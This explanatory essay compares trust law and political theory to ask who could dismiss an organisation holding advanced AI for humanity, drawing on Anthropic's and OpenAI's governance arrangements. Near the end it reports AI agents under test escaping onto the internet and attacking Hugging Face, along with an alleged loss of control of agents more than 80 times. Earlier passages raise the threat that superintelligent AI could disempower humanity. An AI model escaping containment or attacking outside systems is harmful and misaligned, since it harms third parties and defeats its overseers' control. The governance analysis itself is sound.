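# Who can remove a trustee when the beneficiaries are all of humanity

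## What it means to hold advanced AI in trust for humanity

In a trust, one person holds property and must use it for someone else. Families have long used trusts for land and money, and some AI organizations now describe their work in similar terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in *Our structure* that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. Some researchers would instead put the technology under a treaty. Each of these plans gives a small group power over the technology and a duty to use it for everyone else.

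In a family trust, someone can dismiss a trustee who does the job badly. Humanity cannot meet, vote or sue as one body, so someone else would have to hold the removal power, the legal authority to dismiss a trustee against the trustee's will. Nobody has settled who that should be, and most of the competing answers borrow from ordinary trust law.

### The parts of a trust, and who can dismiss a trustee

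Suppose a grandmother, Ruth, gives her brother Carl £200,000 to look after for her two grandchildren, Amy and Ben. She signs a deed that requires Carl to spend the money on their education and divide whatever is left between them. Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates the trust. Carl is the trustee, Amy and Ben are the beneficiaries, and the deed contains the terms. The bank takes its instructions from Carl, but he has a fiduciary duty to use his control only for the grandchildren. If he lends the money to his own business, he breaks the trust, even if the business does well.

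Trusteeship is an office that outlasts the person who holds it. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1606* (2013), a bill for a state trust code, the word "trustee" covers successors and co-trustees as well as the original trustee. So Ruth's trust continues if Carl dies or leaves. If he refuses to leave, there are three places to look for someone who can remove him.

The beneficiaries may be able to remove a trustee themselves. Under section 19 of the English *Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996*, Amy and Ben can direct Carl in writing to retire, without proving that he did anything wrong. Both must be adults with mental capacity, and together they must have an absolute right to the whole fund. Both must give the direction, and either can stop it by withdrawing in writing before Carl has complied. After he retires, there must be at least two trustees or a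 trust corporation (a company qualified to act as trustee). Ruth can prevent this kind of removal by excluding the section in her deed or by naming someone there to appoint new trustees. Under some American statutes, the settlor must agree as well as all the beneficiaries, as the Oklahoma lawyer Jim Milton describes in the ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees*.

Ruth could also have named a protector in the deed, someone who watches the trustee and often has the power to dismiss and replace him. A family friend in that position can act in an afternoon without persuading anyone, but Amy and Ben then depend on the friend.

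A court can also remove a trustee. Under the Maine Legislature's *Removal of trustee*, whose wording many American states share, the settlor, a co-trustee or a beneficiary may ask a judge to do so, and a judge may also act unasked. The judge needs one of four grounds. The first two are a serious breach of trust and a quarrel between co-trustees that substantially impairs the running of the trust. The third is that the trustee is unfit, unwilling or persistently ineffective, and that removal best serves the beneficiaries. The fourth is a substantial change of circumstances, or a request from all the qualified beneficiaries (broadly, those with a present claim on the fund or the next claim in line). Even a unanimous request is not enough by itself, because on this fourth ground the judge must also find that removal serves all the beneficiaries and fits the trust's material purposes, and that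 a suitable replacement is available.

Humanity could not use the English route as it stands. The beneficiaries can never all be adults, because some will always be children. Unanimity is also unattainable. If a hundred beneficiaries each had a 99% chance of signing, and decided independently, all of them would sign only about 37% of the time. With a thousand, the chance falls below one in 20,000. That leaves either a looser political version of the beneficiaries' power, such as a vote, or a guardian, an official or a court acting for everyone.

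### Removing a trustee is not the same as ending the trust

People who want a trustee removed often want something else as well. Their aims can involve four different acts, and the same person may not have the power to do all of them.

| Act | In Ruth's trust | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the trustee | Carl loses his office | The terms and the grandchildren's rights |
| Choosing the successor | Dana, a neighbour, takes over from Carl | The terms and the grandchildren's rights |
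| Changing the terms | The fund may now pay for a first home as well as education | Carl, in office under new instructions |
| Ending the trust (termination) | Amy and Ben take the money outright | No trustee and no duty |

American trust law treats these acts separately. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute for the states to adopt, has one section for removal, another for vacancies and successors, and a separate group for modification and termination. Most of its rules are defaults that the drafter of a trust can override, so Ruth could give each power to a different relative. Removal alone only creates a vacancy. The Massachusetts General Laws' *Vacancy in trusteeship; appointment of successor* treats that vacancy like one caused by death or resignation, and nobody has to fill it if a co-trustee remains in office.

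AI companies have also separated the power to appoint directors from the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI's charity has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but only a non-exclusive right to remove them. Someone else could therefore remove a director, but that power is weak because the charity could appoint a replacement with the same views.

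The more unusual power at Anthropic is over the trust itself. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that such a supermajority can also terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Termination would remove a bad trustee but leave nobody in its place, which makes it an odd remedy for a trustee's neglect of humanity's interests.

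Conversely, the duty can survive when control changes hands. Anthropic's trust works through a special class of stock. Reuters reporters write in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that even if that stock passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

### Three forms of AI trustee

An AI trustee is any person or body that controls advanced AI and has a duty, in law or under its charter, to use that control for humanity. It could take at least three forms, two of which existed as of December 2026.

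One arrangement is a trust that elects a company's directors. Directors choose the chief executive and oversee the business, so whoever elects most of them, normally the stockholders, ultimately decides who runs it. Anthropic created special stock for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, the trust can also remove these directors.

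A charity can do a similar job. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Its control comes from special voting rights that no other stockholder has. It owns a minority of the company, and held 26% of the equity when OpenAI completed this arrangement in October 2025.

The remaining form is an international body that governments would create by treaty. It might build advanced AI itself, as a joint project, or license the work of others. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that includes some licensing, though their main aim is to halt the most dangerous work. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for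 those that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. No international body runs or licenses advanced AI today.

How literally to take the word "trust" depends on the form of the arrangement. At Anthropic it is a legal term, because the company organized its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust under Delaware common law. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of named people, so no member of the public can sue the trustees as a beneficiary. The trust is also narrower than its name suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), points out that it owns one share of special stock. It does not own the models or the computers.

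Those belong to the company, whose directors are not trustees in the strict sense. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. A trustee like Carl may not weigh Amy's school fees against an outside investor's returns.

OpenAI's foundation is a charity whose directors have a legal duty, though nobody calls them trustees. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced concessions to ensure that OpenAI's charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Calling an international body a "trustee" would be a political analogy. Its duties would come from what its member states agreed, and trust law would add to those duties only if the drafters included it.

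Both existing forms also place one overseer above another. Anthropic's trustees can dismiss directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Somebody has to be at the top, and at Anthropic it is the trustees, who elect their own successors. Dismissing a company director is ordinary corporate business, but it is harder to settle who can remove members of the body at the top.

### Two errors and four tests

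Whoever holds the power to remove a trustee can make two mistakes. They can dismiss a trustee who was keeping to the trust (wrongful removal) or leave in place one who has broken it (failed removal). Amy and Ben make the first mistake if they force Carl out because he refused to buy them a car. If Carl is stealing but stays because Ben won't sign the direction to remove him, the removal has failed.

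Most safeguards against removing a good trustee make it more likely that a bad one stays, and vice versa. Maine's requirement of a *serious* breach protects honest trustees from disgruntled relatives, but it can also keep in office a trustee whose breach the judge considers minor. Interim orders are one way to reduce this trade-off. A Maine judge can use them to protect the property before deciding on removal, which limits the harm a bad trustee can do in the meantime without dismissing a good one.

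Both errors are harder to avoid with AI because it is harder to tell whether the trustee has broken the trust. Ruth's deed mentions education, and a school bill either is or isn't an education expense, but "the benefit of humanity" is less definite. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. People could disagree about whether a trustee who delays a medical AI for safety testing is keeping to the trust or betraying it.

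The stakes are different too. A court can order Carl to repay what he took, but Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. If they are right, some failed removals would have no remedy. That doesn't mean removal should be easy, because a wrongful removal could put the same AI into the hands of someone worse, and that might be just as permanent.

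A candidate for the removal power therefore has to pass four tests. The first is legitimacy, which means that the people affected by a dismissal need some reason to accept the remover's right to dismiss the trustee. If a stranger sends Carl a letter of dismissal, he and his bank can ignore it. An AI trustee's decisions affect people in every country, most of whom never chose the trustee and would not have chosen the remover either.

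The next test is whether the body with the power of removal can resist capture, which happens when someone it should be checking, or an outsider with private aims, gains decisive influence over it. A captured body can commit both errors, sparing its friends and dismissing honest trustees who get in the way. Overlapping membership is one warning sign. In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, reported that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the board of the company the foundation controls.

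Speed matters because a correct decision to remove a trustee can come too late. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If removal required two years of hearings, much of that development could happen before the trustee was removed. But removing a trustee within a day leaves little time to hear the trustee's side, which makes wrongful removals more likely.

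The last test is whether anyone can enforce the removal. When Carl retires under the English statute, he must do whatever is necessary to transfer the fund to the remaining or new trustees, and a bank can complete the transfer with some paperwork. An AI company also depends on its staff, who can refuse to cooperate. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Gioino, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back.

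## The case for letting humanity dismiss the trustee itself

If an AI trustee holds its power for humanity, humanity is the obvious candidate to dismiss it. The English philosopher John Locke made this argument about kings and parliaments in his *Second Treatise* of 1689, using the language of trusts. He held that a legislature has only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends. If it plainly neglects or opposes those ends, it forfeits the power. The power then returns to the people who gave it, and they may place it wherever they think safest.

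Locke wrote that "The People shall be Judge" of whether a ruler has broken his trust, because anyone who appoints a deputy must still be able to discard him when he fails. He argued that if this rule is reasonable in private matters, it should also apply where the welfare of millions is at stake and a breach is harder to put right.

The analogy with AI is imperfect because Locke's people are both settlor and beneficiaries. They hand over the power and are supposed to gain from it, whereas humanity handed nothing to Anthropic or OpenAI. In the family trust, Ruth appointed Carl, so Locke's reasoning about deputies would let her, but not Amy and Ben, dismiss him. Locke also has an argument that doesn't depend on who made the appointment. He thought nobody has a right to destroy himself, so nobody can give another person absolute power over his life, and people always keep the right to get rid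 of someone who claims that power. This argument applies to AI only if a trustee really could put everyone's survival at risk.

Locke also answered the worry that such a right would bring down governments whenever people took offence. He wrote that people are slow to leave their old arrangements and will put up with great mistakes until "a long train of Abuses" makes the design visible. He was in effect predicting few wrongful removals and many failed ones. Yet he also insisted that people may act before a tyranny is complete, because after that it is too late for a remedy. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and a public that acts only after years of abuses may be too slow for AI.

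Locke never supplied a procedure for the people to dismiss their ruler. In his account, their power takes effect only once the government has dissolved. If the ruler rejects their verdict, no judge on earth can settle the matter, and they are left with an "appeal to Heaven", which in practice meant resisting by force.

### Why a kind trustee would not be enough

Locke's argument starts from a breach of trust. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives a reason to want the power to dismiss even a trustee who has behaved well. Pettit thinks people are free only when they are not subject to someone else's will, however kind. A Roman slave with an indulgent master could do as he liked, but only while the master remained indulgent. Pettit compares a choice to a set of doors. Even if they are all open, a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his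 own discretion is in charge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of an empire that leaves one of its colonies largely alone. The colony revolts and wins, and its new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. People there now face more interference, but few of us would say that independence made them less free. An AI trustee that nobody could remove would be in the empire's position even if all its decisions were good.

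Such a trustee can also get its way without doing anything. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, points out that a slave will shape his conduct to suit a master who might step in. A government that ran its hospitals on one company's models would have a similar reason not to annoy the company.

An objection that goes back to William Paley in 1785 is that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for being safe from interference, and that people with a reliably good trustee are already safe. Pettit answers that there are different ways of being safe, and having a good-natured master is a poor one because you still have a master. On this view, choosing AI trustees for their good character does not make up for having no way to dismiss them.

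A sceptic might find this argument persuasive as far as it goes but still ask why *humanity* must do the dismissing. Republicans, as philosophers call people who hold this view of freedom, disagree about this. Some think power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it, and a court could apply such rules. Others, including Pettit, think the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he holds the key on her terms and must return it if she gives that notice.

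Pettit wants the public to elect legislators, but he prefers that judges and the heads of specialized agencies be appointed, under rules that keep them open and accountable, because elections would tempt them to please a faction. An AI trustee looks more like one of these appointed officials than like a parliament. His argument therefore counts strongly against a trustee whom nobody can remove, but gives much less support to removal by direct vote.

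The power to dismiss a trustee also has a limit specific to AI: it helps only while people can still control the AI that the trustee holds. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that republicans usually respond to domination by restructuring institutions or replacing officials. If a superintelligent system could overpower its overseers simply because it was so much more capable, replacing the officials would not change that gap in capability.

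### The rule in *Saunders v Vautier*

English law lets some beneficiaries go well beyond dismissing a trustee and claim the trust property early. *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) describes the 1841 case this power comes from. A man left East India Company stock on trust for a child, Vautier. The trustees were to save up the income until Vautier was 25 and then give him everything. When he turned 21, then the age of majority, he asked for all of it at once. The judge, Lord Langdale, held that he did not have to wait.

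Later courts built a wider rule on this decision. Beneficiaries can now end a trust and take the property whatever the terms say, provided that they meet every one of these conditions:

- Trustees or a court can identify everyone with an interest in the property, including those whose interest depends on some future event.
- All of them are adults of sound mind.
- Between them they have a right to the whole of the property.
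- They all agree.

This rule is about ending a trust, but beneficiaries can also use it to replace a trustee. If Amy and Ben can take the money away from Carl, they can give it to Dana to hold on the same terms. Ruth can exclude the statutory power to make Carl retire, but she cannot exclude this rule just by forbidding its use. To keep the grandchildren from using it, she would have to give them less than the whole fund, for example by leaving part of it to someone else.

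Humanity meets none of the conditions. No list of its members could stay complete, because about 250 babies are born every minute, and "humanity" in a company's charter presumably also includes people who will be born next century. About 2.4 billion living people are under 18, and many adults lack the mental capacity to consent.

The condition that the beneficiaries own the property is less obvious. At a later hearing in Vautier's case, a judge found that the stock was already his, so it would have passed under his will if he had died at 23. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so nobody has a share of it to leave in a will. Its one piece of special stock would also be useless to people if it were divided eight billion ways.

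Unanimity is unlikely with a thousand beneficiaries and even less likely with eight billion. If only one person in a million refused to sign, there would still be about 8,000 refusals. The trustee, being human, is also a beneficiary and could veto his own dismissal by refusing to sign.

### Where the legal repairs stop

Lawyers met most of these problems long ago in ordinary families. Their repairs help a little, and each has a price.

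Consent is easiest to obtain for children and the unborn. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, an English court can agree to a change on behalf of people who cannot agree for themselves, generally if the change benefits them. It cannot agree on behalf of a competent adult who refuses. Even if a court consented for every child on Earth, some 5.6 billion adults would still have to agree, and if one in a million refused, about 5,600 people would block the plan. The judge would also have decided for 2.4 billion living people and everyone yet to be born, so it would be hard to say that humanity had acted for itself.

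American law is more willing to overrule a holdout, but it gives beneficiaries less power. In *Claflin v Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts father had left money to his son in instalments at 21, 25 and 30. The son, like Vautier, asked for the rest early. The court made him wait because it saw no good reason to disregard the father's wishes. The case led to the rule that beneficiaries cannot end a trust if that would defeat one of its "material purposes". That rule would probably prevent most early terminations of a trust whose whole purpose is to keep AI development safe. Replacing the trustee is easier to reconcile with that purpose. The Uniform Trust Code lets a court approve a termination over a beneficiary's objection if it could have approved a unanimous request and can adequately protect the objector. This removes the individual beneficiary's veto by giving the decision to a judge, but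 it does not apply to charitable trusts.

For a few years, Guernsey seemed to offer a way around people who do not exist yet. In the *Rusnano* case of 2019, its Court of Appeal let a sole beneficiary end a trust even though someone had a power to add more beneficiaries. A drafter could have tried to exploit this by naming everyone now alive and creating a power to add each newborn, so that the living could act without waiting for the rest. (The children among them would still have been a problem.)

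The decision alarmed trust lawyers for a different reason. Rich families often use trusts that name a charity such as the Red Cross and add the intended beneficiaries later, to keep their names private. After *Rusnano*, the charity could take all the property. Jersey, whose law had used similar wording, changed it so that beneficiaries can no longer end a trust if anyone else could still become a beneficiary, or if the trust's terms direct property to a purpose, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Saunders v Vautier, Rusnano and the recent amendment to Article 43* (2026). The States of Guernsey's *Trusts Law Amendments* (2026) proposed to confine the power to end a trust to closed classes of beneficiaries, and humanity is far from a closed class. The island's legislature approved the package in May 2026, according to Mourant's *Amendments to Guernsey's trusts law*, though officials still had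 to draft the legislation.

Wilde's *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply* (2023) argues that only half of the rule applies to charities. A charity that must wait for a gift can demand it now, as the House of Lords held in 1895, and it can agree to take a different amount. The other half would matter most here, but nobody can use the rule to replace the charitable purpose with another or to take the property out of charity. Members of the public cannot use even the half that applies, which belongs to the charity itself, its trustees or the public officials who enforce charitable trusts.

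### A world referendum

Since unanimity is out of reach, the natural substitute is a majority. Locke defended majority rule in an earlier chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*. Illness and business keep people away from any assembly, and those who attend disagree, so a community that required everyone's consent would dissolve at once. To act at all, it has to follow the majority. But Locke thought a majority could bind only people who had each agreed to form a community with the others. Humanity has never made such an agreement, so a farmer in Peru who lost a world vote could fairly object that she never agreed to be bound by the result.

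The best reply on behalf of a referendum is that she never agreed to the AI trustee either. By Pettit's test, she has no complaint if she shared control equally with everyone else and nobody rigged the process, because she can then put the result down to tough luck rather than a hostile will. But Pettit applies this test to countries. He says a worldwide society is possible in principle but impractical because of the differences between countries.

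Nobody has ever held a world referendum, and the practical difficulties would be large. Someone would have to compile the roll of voters, print the question in thousands of languages and count the votes. According to the country population figures in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), seven countries contain over half of the world's people. China alone has 18%, and it does not hold competitive national elections. If each government ran the poll on its own territory, the result could reflect what governments want rather than what their people want.

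A removal rule must also set the share of votes needed to dismiss the trustee. Pettit suggests that changes to a country's basic constitutional framework might need a supermajority in a referendum, to stop one group from taking power over another. Requiring two-thirds of the votes for removal would better protect an honest trustee from a passing panic, but it would also let a dishonest one stay in office by winning over just over a third of the voters.

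The trustee would have unusual means of winning over voters, since it might run the AI systems they consulted about the vote. Locke considered it a breach of trust in itself for a ruler to use the resources of his office to win over electors in advance, and wrote that this poisons the source of public security. Such manipulation would give people good grounds to remove the trustee, but they would have to notice it while it was influencing them.

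### An assembly drawn by lot

A smaller body, such as a citizens' assembly, could spend more time on the evidence. Its members are ordinary people picked by lottery to hear evidence, discuss it and reach a conclusion. The closest thing so far to a worldwide assembly is the Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change. Its organizers wanted to build citizen power independent of institutions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

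The Global Assembly chose its members through two lotteries. In the first, a computer picked 100 points on the globe, with the odds weighted by population and a cap to stop the largest countries from dominating. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. Near each point, a local organization recruited four to six candidates. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how a second lottery then picked 100 members from the pool of 675 to match the world's population by gender, age, geography, education and attitude to climate change. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks.

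On paper, the match was very good. Half the members were women, and about a third had either never been to school or left before they were 12. Recruitment was messier in practice. Curato and colleagues interviewed many of those involved and found that some members were friends or coworkers of their recruiters, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. The pandemic made it hard to knock on doors. One recruiter in Latin America said that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous, and some recruiters in authoritarian countries struggled to invite random people to a political event.

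A hundred people is also a small sample for a decision this large. Suppose 55% of the world's adults would vote to dismiss a trustee. A random draw of 100 would lack a majority for dismissal about 18% of the time. With 1,000 members, the size the organizers hope to reach, that would happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 draws. Members might change their minds as they learned more, which is the reason for holding an assembly.

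Critics of both votes and assemblies can argue that the real power belongs to whoever organizes them, because that person decides when to ask, what to ask and which experts to call. The Global Assembly gives them some evidence. A committee of experts chose its question and its speakers, and the speakers testified in recorded videos, so members had little chance to question them. Members told interviewers that it felt like a class, with the facilitators as teachers. About a third had said beforehand that they did not think climate change was a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they studied. Radical criticism of economic growth was missing too, and they suggest that the committee's framing may be part of the reason. The sceptics may have changed their minds or kept quiet, but outsiders can't easily tell which, and if a trustee's job were at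 stake, the losing side would assume that the organizers had steered the result.

Whoever narrows a wide-open question like "How can humanity address the climate and ecological crisis?" has a lot of influence, but "Should this trustee stay in office?" leaves much less room for that. A trust's charter could fix that wording years in advance, along with the events that trigger a vote, so that nobody could pick a convenient moment. Assembly members could call their own witnesses and cross-examine the trustee's. The Global Assembly published the code for its lotteries, so outsiders could check the draw, and Curato and colleagues recommend giving people beyond the organizers a say in the agenda. An organizer bound by such rules would still have influence, but less than a guardian who could both choose the question and decide the answer.

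The case for letting humanity dismiss the trustee seems stronger if the decision is made by an assembly rather than a referendum, because an assembly needs only a few hundred honest recruiters, while a referendum needs honest officials almost everywhere. An assembly is also quicker, although the Global Assembly took about half a year from its first lottery to its last session. A standing panel, chosen before any dispute arose, could start work within days, but a trustee who knew the members' names would have years to befriend them.

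## The case for public officials: attorneys general and charity regulators

When a trust benefits people at large instead of named individuals, they cannot act together, so charity law has a public official sue on behalf of all of them. This arrangement already exists, whereas a citizens' assembly that could dismiss an AI trustee would have to be built from scratch.

Suppose Ruth had left her £200,000 to educate poor children in Leeds. Thousands of children might benefit from the fund, but none of them owns any part of it, so none could show that Carl had kept back money that was theirs. Legal fees might use up the whole fund if every resident of Leeds could sue, but Carl might keep the money if nobody could. English law put charities under the protection of the Crown, and the attorney general, the Crown's chief law officer, brought cases for the public. American states copied this system,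 with their own attorneys general doing the work.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, as the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). The state's Supreme Court then let trustees and others with a "special interest" sue as well, partly because leaving enforcement to one office was impractical. It remained wary of harassing lawsuits from the general public. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, also lets the person who created the trust sue. Someone who benefits only as a member of the public still lacks standing, the right to bring the complaint to court.

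The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". In law, then, humanity already has a representative, the attorney general of a state of about a million people.

### How an official removes a trustee

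An American attorney general usually has to ask a court to remove a trustee. A case might begin with a complaint, a news story or something odd in a charity's accounts. The attorney general's lawyers demand documents, with a subpoena if necessary, and question the people involved. If they conclude that the trustee has broken the trust, they may offer a settlement in which the trustee resigns and repays the money. If the trustee refuses, they petition a court for removal, and they can ask for an interim order that freezes the fund or puts a temporary manager in charge. A judge hears the trustee's side and decides whether the conduct justifies removal. The trustee can appeal.

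The Charity Commission for England and Wales can remove a trustee without going to court. Under the Charities Act 2011, it first opens a statutory inquiry, which lets it demand documents and answers. If it finds misconduct or mismanagement, or finds that the charity's property needs protection, it can suspend a trustee for up to a year and extend the suspension to two years in total. Removal requires both findings, and the Commission must also show that the trustee was responsible for the misconduct, contributed to it or let it happen. It normally gives him at least a month's notice so that he can respond. He can appeal to a tribunal, which considers the case afresh. If he loses, he cannot serve as a trustee of any other charity unless the Commission waives the ban. Since 2016, he cannot avoid the ban by resigning after he receives notice.

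The Commission uses this power sparingly. It has about 500 staff and a register of about 170,000 charities. In a typical year it opens dozens of statutory inquiries and removes a trustee in only a minority of them.

The English design is better at avoiding failed removals, because one body can investigate a trustee, suspend him within days and then dismiss him. But it carries a greater risk of wrongful removals, since the body that accuses the trustee also judges him, and the tribunal can review the decision only afterwards. In an American state, an independent judge has to agree first, which can take years if the trustee has good lawyers.

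### The Bishop Estate

Hawaii's attorney general used the American procedure against the trustees of the Bishop Estate, one of the richest charities in the country. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left her land in trust for what became the Kamehameha Schools. By the 1990s, the estate was Hawaii's largest private landowner, with assets worth billions of dollars, and each of its five trustees made roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year.

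Under the princess's will, the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court chose the trustees. The trustees in 1997 included Richard Wong, a former president of the state senate, and Henry Peters, a former speaker of the state house. If anyone challenged the trustees in court, the last appeal would go to the same justices.

In May 1997, students, parents and former pupils marched to protest how the trustees, especially Lokelani Lindsey, were running the schools. That August, five well-known local figures, including a federal judge, published an essay called "Broken Trust" in the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin*. They accused the trustees of serving themselves and the justices of appointing trustees for political reasons. Within days, Governor Ben Cayetano told his attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. By the end of the year, four of the five justices had announced they would stop choosing trustees.

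Bronster spent a year fighting the trustees for documents, and in September 1998 she petitioned a court to remove trustees. She alleged that they had overpaid themselves, invested their own money in the same deals as the estate, and accumulated income that should have been spent on education. An independent court-appointed reviewer had already criticized them for hoarding income.

Others forced the trustees out. Two of the trustees, Oswald Stender and Gerard Jervis, had sued to remove Lindsey, and on 6 May 1999 a judge permanently removed her for breaching her duties. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, had threatened to withdraw the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left, which could have cost the charity hundreds of millions of dollars in back taxes. The trustees could hardly negotiate fairly over their own departure, so the court had appointed substitutes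 to deal with the tax authority. On 7 May, a second judge temporarily removed Wong, Peters and Jervis and accepted Stender's offer to step aside. All five had left permanently by the end of the year.

Bronster had lost her job nine days before that order. Cayetano had nominated her for a second term, but on 28 April the state senate, where Wong had once presided, voted 14 to 11 against her. Cayetano and many of the protesters attributed the vote to the investigation, while some senators had other complaints about her work. Her successor continued the case.

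Bronster took on trustees who had friends in the legislature and on the highest court, and the trustees lost their positions. But it took 21 months, and might have taken much longer without a federal agency that Hawaii's politicians could not control. The senate's vote against reappointing her came too late to save the trustees, but might have saved them a year earlier. California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so legislators there could not decline to reappoint one. A company that wanted a friendlier official would have to back an opponent at the next election.

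### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI is the first large AI developer to face these powers. In 2024 it planned to end its charity's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, opened a review that October. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated. After both intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in charge. In October 2025, Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Bonta signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

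The company's directors may now consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. A Safety and Security Committee of the charity's board can halt the release of a model, but the officials' rights are more limited.

| | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the official may see | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | Quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff, twice-yearly meetings with a committee of the charity's board, and timely information about operations |
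| What the official may object to | No veto among the published commitments | No veto, but 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker voting rights for itself or a headquarters outside California |
| What the official may enforce | The charity's duties to its beneficiaries, through the courts | The agreement, in San Francisco's Superior Court, and the state's charity law |
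| Whether the official may dismiss a director | No | No |

The 21 days' notice gives Bonta time to ask a judge to stop a change, and he can hire experts at the charity's expense to review it. But he would still need a legal ground. The charity's promise to keep control lasts only as long as it holds its special voting stock, which its board can decide to give up. Bonta would presumably get 21 days' notice of that too, because control of the company would change.

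An attorney general who wanted to remove the charity's own directors would have to sue. A California statute lets the state's attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority. But the statute was written for California corporations, and OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware, so Bonta would first have to persuade a judge that it applied. Jennings would have to rely on her general authority to sue for the charity's beneficiaries. Bonta's agreement reserves all his rights, so he did not give up this option.

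Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, provided some evidence in 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that its questions had held up others. The Not For Private Gain campaign (2026) welcomed this but found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff for overseeing the company. In September 2026 the charity appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director who does not also sit on the company's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, it did so about six weeks before the agreement's deadline.

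### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The agreements were seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, but decided they did not need to stop the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

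Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued both the charity and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

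Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, it is a poor sign for the 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised his office timely information about its operations. A year later, he says he could not get that information even with a subpoena. An official who cannot find out what a trustee is doing will struggle to prove that the trustee should be removed.

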